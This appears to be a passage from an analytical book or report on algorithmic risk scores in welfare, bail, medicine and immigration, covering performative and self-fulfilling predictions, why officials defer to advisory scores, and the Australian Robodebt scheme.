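Even an accurate prediction of the right outcome may not show whether acting would help. Sometimes the prediction is enough. In an example from Raji and colleagues, someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only a forecast of rain, because everybody knows that umbrellas keep people dry. When people don't know what an action will do, they also need an estimate of its effect.

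Say the agency can afford to send monthly reminders to only some claimants, asking them to report their wages. Ruth's risk of an overpayment next year is 0.30 without a reminder. She already reports on time, so a reminder would only reduce it to 0.28. Another claimant, Daniel, has a risk of 0.20, but he tends to forget, and a reminder would reduce his risk to 0.05. Sending reminders to 100 people like Ruth would prevent 2 overpayments, while sending them to 100 people like Daniel would prevent 15. If the agency chose the claimants with the highest risk, it would send the reminders to Ruth's group.

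Raji and colleagues write Y(0) for a person's outcome if the agency does nothing and Y(1) for the outcome if it acts. An agency that targets by risk acts when the expected Y(0), given what it knows about the person, is above a threshold. An agency that targets by effect acts when the expected difference between Y(1) and Y(0) is large enough. A standard risk score estimates at best only Y(0).

The same prediction can also inform decisions with very different effects. US courts use the predicted chance that a defendant will miss a court date when they consider both detention and supervised release, which lets the defendant go home under certain conditions. Detention physically prevents most new offences but greatly restricts the defendant's liberty. The effects of supervised release are much less certain. Liu and colleagues report that it consists of electronic monitoring in Cook County, Illinois,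 while a pilot in Queens, New York, offered counsellors and social services. Closer surveillance can also catch more people breaking their release conditions, which makes their outcomes worse. A judge can't learn from a high risk score whether a particular defendant would do better with an ankle monitor, a counsellor or neither.

Evidence from education is mixed. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, an advising programme that used student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. An observational study of Wisconsin's system for identifying likely school dropouts found weak or no effects. The studies differ in design and setting, so comparing them doesn't prove that advising explains the different results. But the trial tested the whole programme, including what advisers did for students, and an institution needs that kind of evidence before it claims that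 a score helps people.

Institutions still have good reasons to target by risk. Some cities allocated scarce housing using the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire that assesses a homeless person's vulnerability. A city may want to house the most vulnerable people first even if others would benefit more, and baseline risk is easier to estimate than the effect of housing someone. Raji and colleagues accept both reasons but think an institution should make this choice openly, not by accident when it adopts an existing tool. They add that if an intervention does little for the people at highest risk, the institution may need to improve the intervention or pay for more of it, and a better ranking wouldn't help. Liu and colleagues cite others who go further and dispute that it is legitimate to make consequential decisions by prediction at all.

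Estimating effects is difficult because nobody can observe both Y(0) and Y(1) for the same person, so the agency will never know what would have happened to Ruth if it had made the other choice. To estimate the average effect of reminders, it could send them to a random half of its claimants and compare how many people in each group are later overpaid. Without a trial, it has to assume that its records include everything that influenced both who got a reminder and who was later overpaid. If caseworkers had sent reminders to people who sounded confused on the phone without recording that confusion, the reminders might look useless or even harmful, even if they worked.

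### Outcomes that nobody observes

Past decisions also affect which outcomes are recorded. If a judge detains a defendant, no one finds out whether he would have come back to court. Researchers call this problem selective labels, because an institution sees the outcome only for people it treated in a certain way. A model trained only on defendants whom judges considered safe enough to release may be wrong about those they detained.

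The benefits agency has the opposite gap. It finds overpayments by reviewing files, so it learns which of the 500 people it reviews were overpaid, but not which of the other 9,500 were. In fact, 850 of those 9,500 were overpaid, or about 9%. If the agency's database marks every unreviewed claimant as correctly paid, the recorded rate for this group is zero. A model fitted to that database will give people outside the band scores that are too low, so caseworkers won't review their files and the agency will get no new data to correct the error.

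The agency can avoid this by reviewing some people's files at random. Reviewing a random sample of 200 files from outside the band would take 25 hours, at 7.5 minutes a file, and would turn up about 18 overpayments. Suspensions and detentions are harder to study this way, because few people would accept jailing low-risk defendants at random to improve a dataset. Releasing some defendants whom a judge would otherwise detain is less objectionable, but many judges would refuse.

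Data can also mislead when institutions have changed their practices since it was collected. If a court has started providing services that help people stay out of trouble, a model trained on older cases will overestimate the risk for current defendants. Koepke and Robinson call such outputs "zombie predictions", as Raji and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both recount. One solution is to estimate the risk separately under each available action, such as the chance of a missed court date with the new services and without them. Those estimates stay useful when the court changes how many people receive the services, although they depend on the same assumptions as other estimates of an action's effects.

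### Predictions that change the outcome

So far, the score itself has not affected the outcome. But a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the borrower a higher interest rate, which makes her more likely to default. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome being predicted. Their definition also covers predictions that prevent the outcome. For example, police may deter crime by sending more officers to a place where a model predicts it.

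An ordinary model has a set of parameters, written θ, and modellers choose θ to make its errors small on a fixed distribution of data. In performative prediction, people respond to the model, so the distribution depends on θ. Perdomo and colleagues write it as D(θ). A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a case z, and the performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

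PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. It is performatively stable if, once it is in use, no other model would have a lower average loss on the resulting data. Retraining a stable model on fresh data gives back the same model.

Institutions usually deal with changing data by retraining. They deploy a model, collect new outcomes, fit a new model and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process converges to a single stable model under a condition with three quantities:

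- ε limits how much the data change when the model changes. If two models are close together, the distributions they produce must be close too.
- γ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards around its minimum. When γ is large, there is a clearly best model for any given dataset.
- β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change.

Retraining converges if ε < γ/β. Roughly, people's reactions to the model must be mild enough that each correction is smaller than the one before. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so if that factor is 0.5, the distance at least halves every round. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that the process reaches the stable point only in the limit, so in practice modellers stop when the updates become small enough.

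If the condition fails, retraining may go on forever. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome never happens when the prediction is at least 0.5 and always happens when it is lower. This could occur if a hospital gave a perfectly effective treatment whenever the predicted risk was 0.5 or more. If the first model predicts a high risk for everyone, the hospital treats everyone and nobody falls ill, so the retrained model predicts a risk of 0. The hospital then stops treating people, everyone falls ill, and the next model predicts a risk of 1. A sharp threshold makes this cycle more likely because a tiny change in the score can completely change what happens to a person.

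### Why a stable model can be a bad one

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that a stable model need not be optimal. Suppose the coin lands heads with probability 0.70 if nobody makes a prediction, and a forecast above 0.5 adds a fifth of its excess over 0.5 to that 0.70. A forecast of 0.70 then raises the true probability to 0.74. Retraining gives a forecast of 0.74, which raises the true probability to 0.748. With further retraining, the process settles at 0.75, where the forecast equals the true probability.

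But the forecast with the smallest average squared error is about 0.83. The coin then lands heads about 77% of the time, so the forecast is too high. Its average error is still lower than that of the accurate forecast of 0.75 (0.183 against 0.188), because it makes the coin more lopsided and lopsided coins are easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together when people's reactions are mild and the loss function is well behaved, so an institution might feel safe using a stable model.

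That would be reassuring if the loss measured everything the institution cared about, but squared error measures only the quality of the prediction. If "heads" means that a borrower defaults, the optimal forecast achieves its lower error by making more people default. A bank could therefore ruin its customers while using a stable or even optimal model.

The benefits agency can get into a similar position without changing whether anyone is overpaid. Suppose it suspends all 500 people in the top band and writes to each of them asking for proof of wages. As before, it has overpaid 150 of them and paid 350 correctly. Of the people it paid correctly, 200 fail to answer. Some have moved, some can't find old payslips, and some are too frightened to open the letter. The agency closes these 200 cases and records them as overpayments. Its database now shows 350 overpayments among 500 people, a rate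 of 0.70, although the true rate is still 0.30.

In a routine check, the modellers would compare the model's scores of 0.30 with the recorded rate of 0.70 and conclude that it underestimated the risk. They would retrain it, and the new model would give people like Ruth a score of 0.70. If the agency suspended another 500 similar people and the same share failed to answer, the recorded rate would be 0.70 again. The new model would look perfectly calibrated, and further retraining wouldn't change it as long as the agency kept treating an unanswered letter as an overpayment.

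A score of 0.70 is below the suspension threshold of 0.80. But if 250 correctly paid claimants had failed to answer instead of 200, the recorded rate would have been 0.80, enough under the agency's own formula to justify the suspensions that produced it. Collecting more data in the same way wouldn't reveal the problem. To find it, someone would have to check a sample of the recorded overpayments against employers' records. In the original example, 200 of the 350 recorded overpayments, or 57%, were false.

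### Self-fulfilling predictions in medicine

Medicine has a similar problem with higher stakes, because doctors sometimes withhold treatment from patients they expect to do badly. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer people because of its side effects. The centre builds a model to predict who will survive six months, and treats only those with good prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they don't get radiotherapy. But their tumours also respond better to it, so the centre is treating the wrong people.

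An invented example shows why the centre might not notice. There are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 60 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group survive six months. Under the new policy, the fast group goes without radiotherapy and only 20 of them survive that long, 20 fewer than before. This widens the gap in survival between the two groups, so the model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks survivors above non-survivors, rises from 0.60 to 0.71. Someone monitoring the AUC would think the model had improved.

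van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if some group has worse outcomes than before. They prove that a model can be both. Their proof covers a simple setting where a single yes-or-no feature divides the patients and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. It shows that this kind of failure can happen, and says nothing about how often it happens in hospitals. They also show that an AUC can fall because a model is helping. If doctors previously treated no one and now give an effective drug to high-risk patients, fewer of those patients have the predicted heart attacks, so the model becomes worse at telling people apart.

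They also show, more surprisingly, that if a model is well calibrated both on historical data and after doctors start using it to choose treatments, it is useless for making those decisions. If the model predicts a 30% risk for a group, good calibration means that 30% have the outcome both before and after doctors start acting on the score, so acting on it hasn't changed how many people have the outcome. Calling such a model useless seems too strong, since doctors could use it to stop giving patients a treatment that doesn't work and has unpleasant side effects. Those patients would be better off even though the predicted outcome stayed the same. But the result does show that good calibration after deployment isn't evidence that a model has improved the outcome it predicts.

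Retraining can make a harmful prediction worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood of patients whose lungs are failing. A hospital decides not to offer ECMO to anyone with less than a 10% chance of survival. Its model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so she doesn't get ECMO and dies. The same happens to similar patients. After five years, the hospital retrains the model, which now predicts a 0% chance of survival for such patients. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but the hospital can't learn that from its own transplant patients.

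Sometimes a prediction would have come true even if nobody had acted on it. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes prophecies that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. A patient who was denied ECMO might have died even with it, in which case withholding it didn't change the outcome. The doctors still can't learn from her death whether the prediction was right, because she would also have died without ECMO if it had been wrong.

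For systems that judge whether further treatment is pointless, *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions have influenced, while admitting that this leaves less data to learn from. It also suggests looking for patients who received treatment despite a poor prediction. That could help the hospital if some doctors had given ECMO to transplant patients anyway, but not if everyone had followed the rule. Balcarcel and colleagues prefer models that predict the outcome under each treatment, along with trials that randomly assign whole hospitals or units to use a model or go without it. They acknowledge that trials are slow and expensive, and that a model may be out of date by the time the results come in.

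### When people see their own scores

A score can also change people's behavior if they learn about it. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Bauer and Gill (2023) tested this online with 566 participants. Each played a borrower in a game with an investor. The investor could hand over 10 units of money, which the experimenters tripled to 30, and the borrower could then repay any amount. A machine-learning model used borrowers' questionnaire answers to predict whether they would repay more than 10 units, which would give the investor a profit.

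Borrowers repaid 12.15 units on average when they heard nothing about a prediction, and 13.45 when they learned that the model had predicted a generous repayment and that the investor had seen this. They repaid only 9.13 when they learned that the investor had seen a selfish prediction and invested anyway, and 10.45 when they knew that the investor hadn't seen the selfish prediction. So part of the drop seems to come from the prediction alone, and part from knowing that the investor had overridden it. Bauer and Gill also asked borrowers what they thought the investor expected. The average answer fell from 12.56 units with no prediction to 5.79 after an overridden selfish one, which suggests that borrowers took the override as a sign that the investor didn't expect much back.

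The effect came mainly from wrong predictions. Bauer and Gill used a separate survey question to classify borrowers as inclined to repay or not. Those inclined to repay gave back an average of 13.73 units without a prediction, but 9.49 when the model had labelled them selfish. Those not inclined to repay gave back 9.41 without a prediction, but 12.46 when the model had labelled them generous. In both cases the average crossed the 10-unit line, so the wrong predictions tended to become right.

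The game involved at most about $3 per borrower, and participants said what they would repay under each possible prediction before learning which one applied to them. People with rent to pay may react differently to a benefits score. Still, a lender that showed customers their scores could later measure higher accuracy because customers had changed their behaviour to match the model's mistakes.

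## Why do advisory scores come to bind the officials who receive them?

Ruth's score of 0.30 is far too low, by the agency's own formula, to justify stopping her payments. A caseworker who knows this may still suspend them if the software recommends it and she could get into trouble for ignoring it. The recommendation changes the consequences she faces for each choice without changing what she believes about Ruth.

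### When departing has a price

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, build a mathematical model around this idea. In a simplified version, departing from "suspend" costs the caseworker d, for instance in extra paperwork, measured in the same units as the agency's other losses. She otherwise shares the agency's costs of 16 for a wrongful suspension and 4 for a missed overpayment. The average cost of suspending stays the same, but continuing to pay now costs p × C_FN + d, where p is her own estimate of the chance of an overpayment. Suspension is the cheaper choice when

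p ≥ (C_FP − d) / (C_FP + C_FN).

With d = 12, the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.2. At Ruth's score of 0.30, the caseworker faces an average loss of 11.2 from suspending her and 13.2 (1.2 + 12) from continuing to pay her. The caseworker therefore suspends her. The agency doesn't bear the 12, so it would have preferred to keep paying her, with an average loss of 1.2 instead of 11.2.

In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, the official incurs an extra penalty, Δ, only when departing from the recommendation turns out to be a mistake. The expected loss from continuing Ruth's payments is then p × (C_FN + Δ), and the threshold for suspending them becomes C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN + Δ). If Δ is 12, the threshold is 0.5 and Ruth's payments continue. The caseworker would suspend them only if Δ were more than about 33.

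Paperwork works like d, because the caseworker has to do it however the case turns out, while blame works more like Δ. So a modest routine burden can have more influence than the threat of a much larger penalty. A caseworker who is certain that the agency has paid Ruth correctly has nothing to fear from Δ, but she still has to do the paperwork, and if d were more than 16 she would suspend someone she knew to be innocent.

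McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons why officials might especially want to avoid mistakes made against a recommendation. Institutions may audit or criticise officials who depart from it. Officials may also have a psychological reason, because people tend to judge an outcome against a reference point and to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. If the recommendation becomes the reference point, a mistake made against it feels worse than the same mistake made with it, even without any threat from a manager.

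A recommendation also carries information, which the official should take into account. McLaughlin and Spiess separate the two effects with an example where the official and the machine each hold part of the evidence. In the agency's terms, the caseworker's reading of the file gives a number between 0 and 1, and the model's reading of its data gives another. All values are equally likely, and the agency has overpaid the claimant exactly when the two numbers add up to at least 1. The caseworker doesn't see the model's number, but the software recommends suspension whenever it is above 0.5. With costs of 16 and 4, the results are as follows:

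| Arrangement | If the software recommends suspension, she suspends when her own number is above | Agency's average loss per claimant |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations at all | 0.80 (her threshold for everyone) | 1.60 |
| Recommendations, with no cost of departing | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Δ = 12 | 0.25 | 1.03 |
| Δ = 60 | 0.10 | 1.70 |

The fall from 0.80 to 0.40 comes from learning, because the caseworker now has good reason to think the model's number is high and so needs less evidence of her own. The later falls happen because she is protecting herself, which wastes what she learned from the file. When Δ is 60, the agency would do better to turn the recommendations off. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that these extra penalties never improve decisions if the official and the institution otherwise agree about how bad each mistake is. The harm is greatest in uncertain cases, where either choice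 could easily be wrong and agreeing with the machine is the only sure way to avoid the penalty.

That agreement is a strong assumption, though, because a legislature might think that judges jail too many people and want to change the consequences judges face for a decision. This is roughly what happened in Kentucky.

### Bail in Kentucky

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) uses a change in Kentucky's bail law to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the score behind it. Institutions usually introduce both at once, so nobody can tell which one changed decisions. In Kentucky, judges could already hear a risk level for each defendant when the state added recommendations in June 2011.

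The risk tool was a checklist worth up to 24 points. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) shows that a pending case counted for 7 of them. Scores of 0 to 5 were low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high. A court employee interviewed the defendant and then phoned a judge, who heard the risk level but not the points and decided within minutes. The new law, HB463, recommended that judges require no money for the release of low- or moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and didn't change how the points were calculated.

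Judges could already learn the risk levels before the law, so it should have had no effect if recommendations matter only because they convey information. Albright tested this on about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Before the law, judges required no money in 31% of low- and moderate-risk cases. Afterwards, that share rose by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk cases.

Albright then compared defendants on either side of the boundary between 13 and 14 points. They are nearly alike, but only those with 13 points or fewer got the recommendation. Those defendants also got a milder label, "moderate" instead of "high", and fewer of them had felony convictions. Both differences existed before the law too, when judges already released defendants just below the boundary without having to post money 6.5 percentage points more often than those just above it. After the law the gap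 was 12.7 percentage points. Subtracting the earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation itself, an increase of about 40% over the 16% release rate for defendants with a score of 14.

HB463 also required judges to consider the risk levels. Considering them had been optional, so some judges may have been reacting to a level they had never asked about before. To estimate how many, Albright used the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap in leniency between the two levels was 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. Correcting for the other 20% leaves an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points, or 30–40%.

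A simpler check supports the same conclusion. Some defendants faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors, so a judge learned almost nothing from being told they were low risk. Release without money still rose by about 15 percentage points in these cases, from 66%.

Albright thinks the law reduced the blame judges face for lenient mistakes. If a released defendant disappears, the judge can say she followed the legislature's recommendation. This matters because, as McKay points out, only lenient mistakes are visible in bail decisions.

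This explanation fits the data, but Albright didn't observe blame or the fear of it. A judge who treated the legislature as an authority in Raz's sense, and followed its guidance because she thought she should, would have behaved the same way. The estimate of the earlier gap at the boundary is also noisy, because Kentucky changed its scoring method in March 2011 and the data from before the law therefore cover less than three months. The correction assumes that judges used the risk levels equally often at both boundaries. Albright dropped the offences for which HB463 told police to issue citations instead of making arrests, but the law had about 110 sections, and some other change in it could still have affected the results. The study was still a working paper in December 2025 (Albright 2025).

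The recommendation clearly influenced judges, but it didn't bind them. In cases where the law advised against requiring money, the share in which judges followed that advice rose 15 points from 31%, so they still required money in roughly half. They could also depart from the recommendation easily, because the reason HB463 required could be a couple of words over the phone, such as "flight risk".

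Albright also describes research on sentencing guidelines showing that when court staff miscalculated the recommended sentence, the sentences that judges imposed shifted with the error. The error contained no information about the defendant, so a judge who knew about it would have had no reason to adjust the sentence because of it.

It is less clear how long such effects last. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that risk tools had little or no effect on incarceration in Kentucky and Virginia, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed them. This doesn't contradict Albright, who studied the first bail decision, not how many people ended up in jail. But *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) recounts a study of sentencing in Virginia in which judges' decisions changed in response to the tool, then moved back toward their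 earlier pattern as judges relied on it less.

### How institutions make departure expensive

AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* describes a score that Polish job centres used from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. The software used 24 pieces of data, eight from registration and the rest from an interview. It put about two thirds of people in the second profile, which received most of the resources. Roughly 30% were put in the third, for people with serious difficulties, and in practice were offered little.

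The government intended the score to be advisory, and clerks could accept or refuse each result. Early statistics indicate that they overrode it in just under 1 in 100 cases. According to AlgorithmWatch, this was because clerks mostly lacked the time to think about individual decisions and feared repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned an override. The rules also made it difficult to change a person's category, according to the research institute HIIG.

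Trust probably doesn't explain why clerks followed the software. In a government evaluation, 44% of job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% concluded that the system should change. These are the views of offices, not individual clerks, but they suggest that people can follow a score almost every time without trusting it.

The ministry that ordered the system had its own reason to want the scores followed. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025) explain in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* that local job centres hadn't answered to the central government since 2000, so the ministry couldn't tell them whom to help. But it could propose laws and build the centres' software, and it did both. An "advisory" score can therefore give a central office influence that it doesn't formally have.

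The 1% override rate can hide some discretion. AlgorithmWatch found that in many areas the computer's result was final, while in others staff treated it as one part of a wider assessment, and sometimes they adjusted decisions to suit what the unemployed person expected. Clerks also had some control over the inputs, because they had to match each person's answer about their main obstacle to finding work to one of 22 options. A clerk who knew how the scoring worked could have chosen an option that led to the profile she wanted, and no override would have appeared in the statistics. Earlier studies found offender managers in the UK and Canada doing this with risk scores. The system ended after Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it in 2018 because the government, not parliament, had decided what data to use.

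The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which searches immigration records and recommends next steps for officials to consider. Officials reportedly have to give a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one. The campaign group Privacy International adds that officials have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. It asks what would stop an official with a backlog from accepting every recommendation, when accepting is so much less work.

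The Home Office answered some of these concerns when someone requested the tool's rules under freedom of information law. It said that IPIC only makes recommendations, that a member of staff accepts or rejects each one, and that there are no targets for accepting or rejecting them. The UK's information regulator, the ICO, quoted this account in a November 2024 decision notice that allowed the department to withhold parts of the rules to protect immigration controls (ICO, 2024). Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, filed with the ICO in August 2025, challenges the tool's large-scale use of migrants' data.

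The absence of targets is relevant, but to a different criticism. Even without a target, officials can be discouraged from rejecting recommendations if rejecting takes longer than accepting. Suppose a rejection takes five minutes more than an acceptance and an official handles 60 recommendations a day. Rejecting all of them would add five hours to her day. The extra five minutes per rejection are the flat cost d, which applies even when she is sure that the recommendation is wrong. How many decisions it changes depends on how often officials would reject recommendations if both choices took equally long.

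Employers can also tie staff appraisals to a prediction. In a US lawsuit, patients and their families allege that the insurer UnitedHealth pressed staff to keep stays in nursing facilities close to the length estimated by a tool called nH Predict. UnitedHealth says the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need and that the company doesn't use it to decide coverage. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed some of the claims but let those for breach of contract go ahead, without deciding whether the allegations were true. If the allegations are true, employees whose jobs depended on matching the estimate had little freedom to depart from it, even though the tool was formally a guide.

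### Trust, workload and blame

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information shows it is wrong. A caseworker with this bias might have Ruth's payslips on her desk and still assume that the score reflects something she can't see. Or she might never open the envelope of payslips, because she thinks the software would have corrected any error in its result. She would make the same mistake even if she faced no penalty for departing from the score and nobody ever found out.

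Workload can make a score binding even on an official who has no faith in the software. Suppose a caseworker has 25 hours for the 500 files in the top band, or three minutes per file, and a fairly broad check takes 7.5 minutes. If she checks 200 files properly and accepts the recommendation on the other 300 without checking, it decides those 300 cases, even though she hasn't judged it to be right and may suspect that it is often wrong.

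In defensive decision-making, an official picks the option that will be easiest to defend later, even if she thinks another would be better. Some of the best evidence comes from elected judges in the United States. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* examines bail decisions around competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and they returned to normal soon after it. Greater trust in the tool is unlikely to explain a change that lasted only a few weeks. The extra detentions made little difference to misconduct before trial.

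Albright gives examples of people under pressure to follow risk scores. A district attorney in Milwaukee faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime. Those calls came partly because the bail didn't match the man's risk assessment. A school therapist described how hard it is when software rates someone as high risk "and you're just going to let them go?" The therapist might have had good reasons to disagree with the rating, but would have had to defend them after a death.

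These causes call for different remedies. Teaching caseworkers about the model's typical errors could reduce automation bias, but it wouldn't help a caseworker who has three minutes per file. More time wouldn't reassure a judge who fears losing her seat. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues that earlier research focused on the cognitive limits that lead people to rely too much on machines and neglected their working conditions. She finds that in the Polish system, policy, organisation, professional norms and the technology itself all affect how well front-line staff can oversee a score.

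People sometimes worry that agreeing with a machine will make them look bad. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes a field experiment on a large online labour platform, in which workers could change their answers after seeing an AI system's recommendations. Evaluators saw how accurate each worker was and, for some workers, also how often they had switched to match the AI. The paper reports that workers whose reliance was visible followed the AI less and performed worse, because they feared that relying on it would suggest a lack of confidence in their own judgement. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, found a similar effect in an online experiment even when other people's opinions had no effect on participants' pay.

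In the simplified model, a penalty for agreeing with the score raises the caseworker's threshold, just as a penalty for departing from it lowers the threshold. If both penalties were 12, they would cancel out and her threshold would return to 0.8. Which penalty is larger probably depends on what people get blamed for. A worker on a labour platform wants to look skilled, whereas a judge or caseworker also has to worry about being blamed if she ignores a warning and somebody gets hurt.

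### When the number crowds out everything else

A score can influence an official even if it comes with no recommendation and there is no penalty for departing from it. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a laboratory experiment by Green and Chen (2021), which found that showing people risk assessments can make them too sensitive to risk, at the expense of other things that matter to a good decision. An official who understands what 0.30 means could still be affected this way when Ruth's risk is a precise figure at the top of the screen and her need for rent money is mentioned somewhere in the file.

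In the agency's formula, this would appear as a lower cost of a wrongful suspension. Only an extreme drop would get Ruth suspended by itself, but a smaller one could do so when combined with d, the cost of departing from the score. If the caseworker gave so little thought to Ruth's rent that she acted as though a wrongful suspension had a cost of 6 instead of 16, a d of only 3 would lower her threshold for suspension to 0.3.

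The effect isn't inevitable outside the laboratory. The Virginia judges saw risk scores but still considered other factors, including the defendant's age. If a score makes people focus on risk, it should matter whether they see a number or a label. An official may find Ruth's score of 0.30 unremarkable but her "top band" label alarming.

### Officials who pick and choose

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines verbatim transcripts of discussions in which caseworkers in a US county decided whether a family's situation warranted government intervention. The transcripts are unusually direct evidence of how people reason about scores, since most studies infer this from decisions or rely on interviews. The caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to very high and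 very low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they pointed out that the algorithm relied too heavily on history and certain risk factors and did not account for context. They rarely changed their decisions to match the score.

Eiermann and colleagues found no principled resistance to the tool among caseworkers, who seem to have treated it as a colleague with limited information, much as Lackey recommends treating an expert. The caseworkers also discussed cases with one another, so one who disagreed with a score could explain her reasons to people who knew the work. A Polish clerk, by contrast, had no time and a suspicious supervisor. These different working conditions may explain much of the difference in behaviour, although the two studies also differ in country, task and method.

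Some English police officers have described using risk scores without always deferring to them. For *Algorithmic policing*, Marciniak (2022) interviewed seven officers in 2018 about a system that combined a person's risk of reoffending with the harm done by their past offences. The officers filtered the list to suit their own priorities and opened case files to see why somebody had scored highly. One woman appeared among the most wanted because her score had risen after police arrested her and more than 20 other people in a murder inquiry. None of them had been charged, and officers took her off the list.

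Police officers also kept working on problems the scores missed. A neighbourhood sergeant said that people involved in persistent low-level offending mattered to the community even if they ranked low. A lack of resources also limited the scores' influence. A chief inspector said that new names kept appearing at the top while his team was still spending months on the old ones, so he relied on instinct and tried to manage perhaps the top one or two.

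But the same chief inspector worried that after an incident someone would ask, "It was there. Why didn't you do it?" The safest response, as he described it, was to look at a high score, decide that it reflected old offences, and be able to show that somebody had looked. Officers were free to disagree with a score as long as they could explain why. In Marciniak's view, they now had to take the scores into account in every decision about priorities. Most of the officers he interviewed were enthusiastic early users describing their own behaviour, so their colleagues may have questioned the scores less, or ignored them more.

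Officials who use scores selectively aren't always exercising good judgement. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed judges in four large US criminal courts and found that they invoked scores selectively to justify punitive decisions, which helped them get through heavy caseloads, protect the public and withstand scrutiny. Such a judge isn't bound by the score, but the defendant may be worse off than under a judge who is, because the score counts only when it supports a harsher outcome.

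Overrides are harder to interpret when officials cite a score only where it supports a decision they have already made. Suppose a caseworker has decided to suspend 100 people, and the software recommends suspension for 40 of them. She cites the score in those 40 files and her professional judgement in the other 60. The scores changed none of her decisions, but in 40 files they gave her a justification that the claimant will find hard to challenge. The agency records 60 overrides, which make her appear to have weighed each case carefully.

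## What happened where the computer's output settled the matter?

In four of the five cases below, a court, an auditor or the agency itself later reviewed decisions based on a computer's output. The fifth involves a face-matching app that US immigration officers still use, and the government and its critics disagree about how much weight officers give its results. Two of the systems, Robodebt and Horizon, had no machine-learned score. Robodebt divided a year's income by 26, and Horizon kept the accounts of post office branches.

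### Robodebt and the average fortnight

Australia calculates many benefits from what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures cover a whole year. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, the country's financial regulator, explains that the Department of Human Services designed the Robodebt scheme to recover overpayments going back to 2010–11, and that the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging". The department spread a person's annual income evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had reported.

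Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in half a year, then loses her job and spends the other half on benefits. She correctly reports zero income for those 13 fortnights. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights of the year, at A$1,000 each, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits.

In an invented example, a benefit pays A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A woman who earns nothing while claiming it is owed the full A$600. If averaging assigns her earnings of A$1,000 a fortnight, she appears to be owed only A$150. The calculation therefore produces an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 over 13 fortnights, although the department paid her the right amount. Averaging also understates her earnings while she was working, but that doesn't reduce the debt, because she claimed nothing in those months.

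The A$26,000 is correct, so more accurate tax data wouldn't have fixed this. The mistake is assuming she earned it evenly over the year. That assumption is harmless for someone with a steady wage but badly wrong for people who move in and out of work, who are also the people most likely to need benefits for part of a year.

A mismatch between the two figures would have been a sensible reason to check her file. Instead, the government sent debt notices, and recipients had to show that the average was wrong, perhaps with payslips from several years earlier. The New Daily (2023) reports that debt collectors contacted some recipients and that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

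Some people challenged their debts successfully. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the first tier of the appeals tribunal ruled against averaging in many decisions, yet the scheme ran until 2019. An appeal could correct one person's debt, but the department kept using the same method on everyone else.

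The Federal Court found the Robodebt scheme unlawful in late 2019, according to the *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The Commonwealth then conceded in a class action that it had no proper legal basis for debts based on averaged tax data. It withdrew about A$1.763 billion in debts and promised to refund the roughly A$751 million it had already collected, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*.

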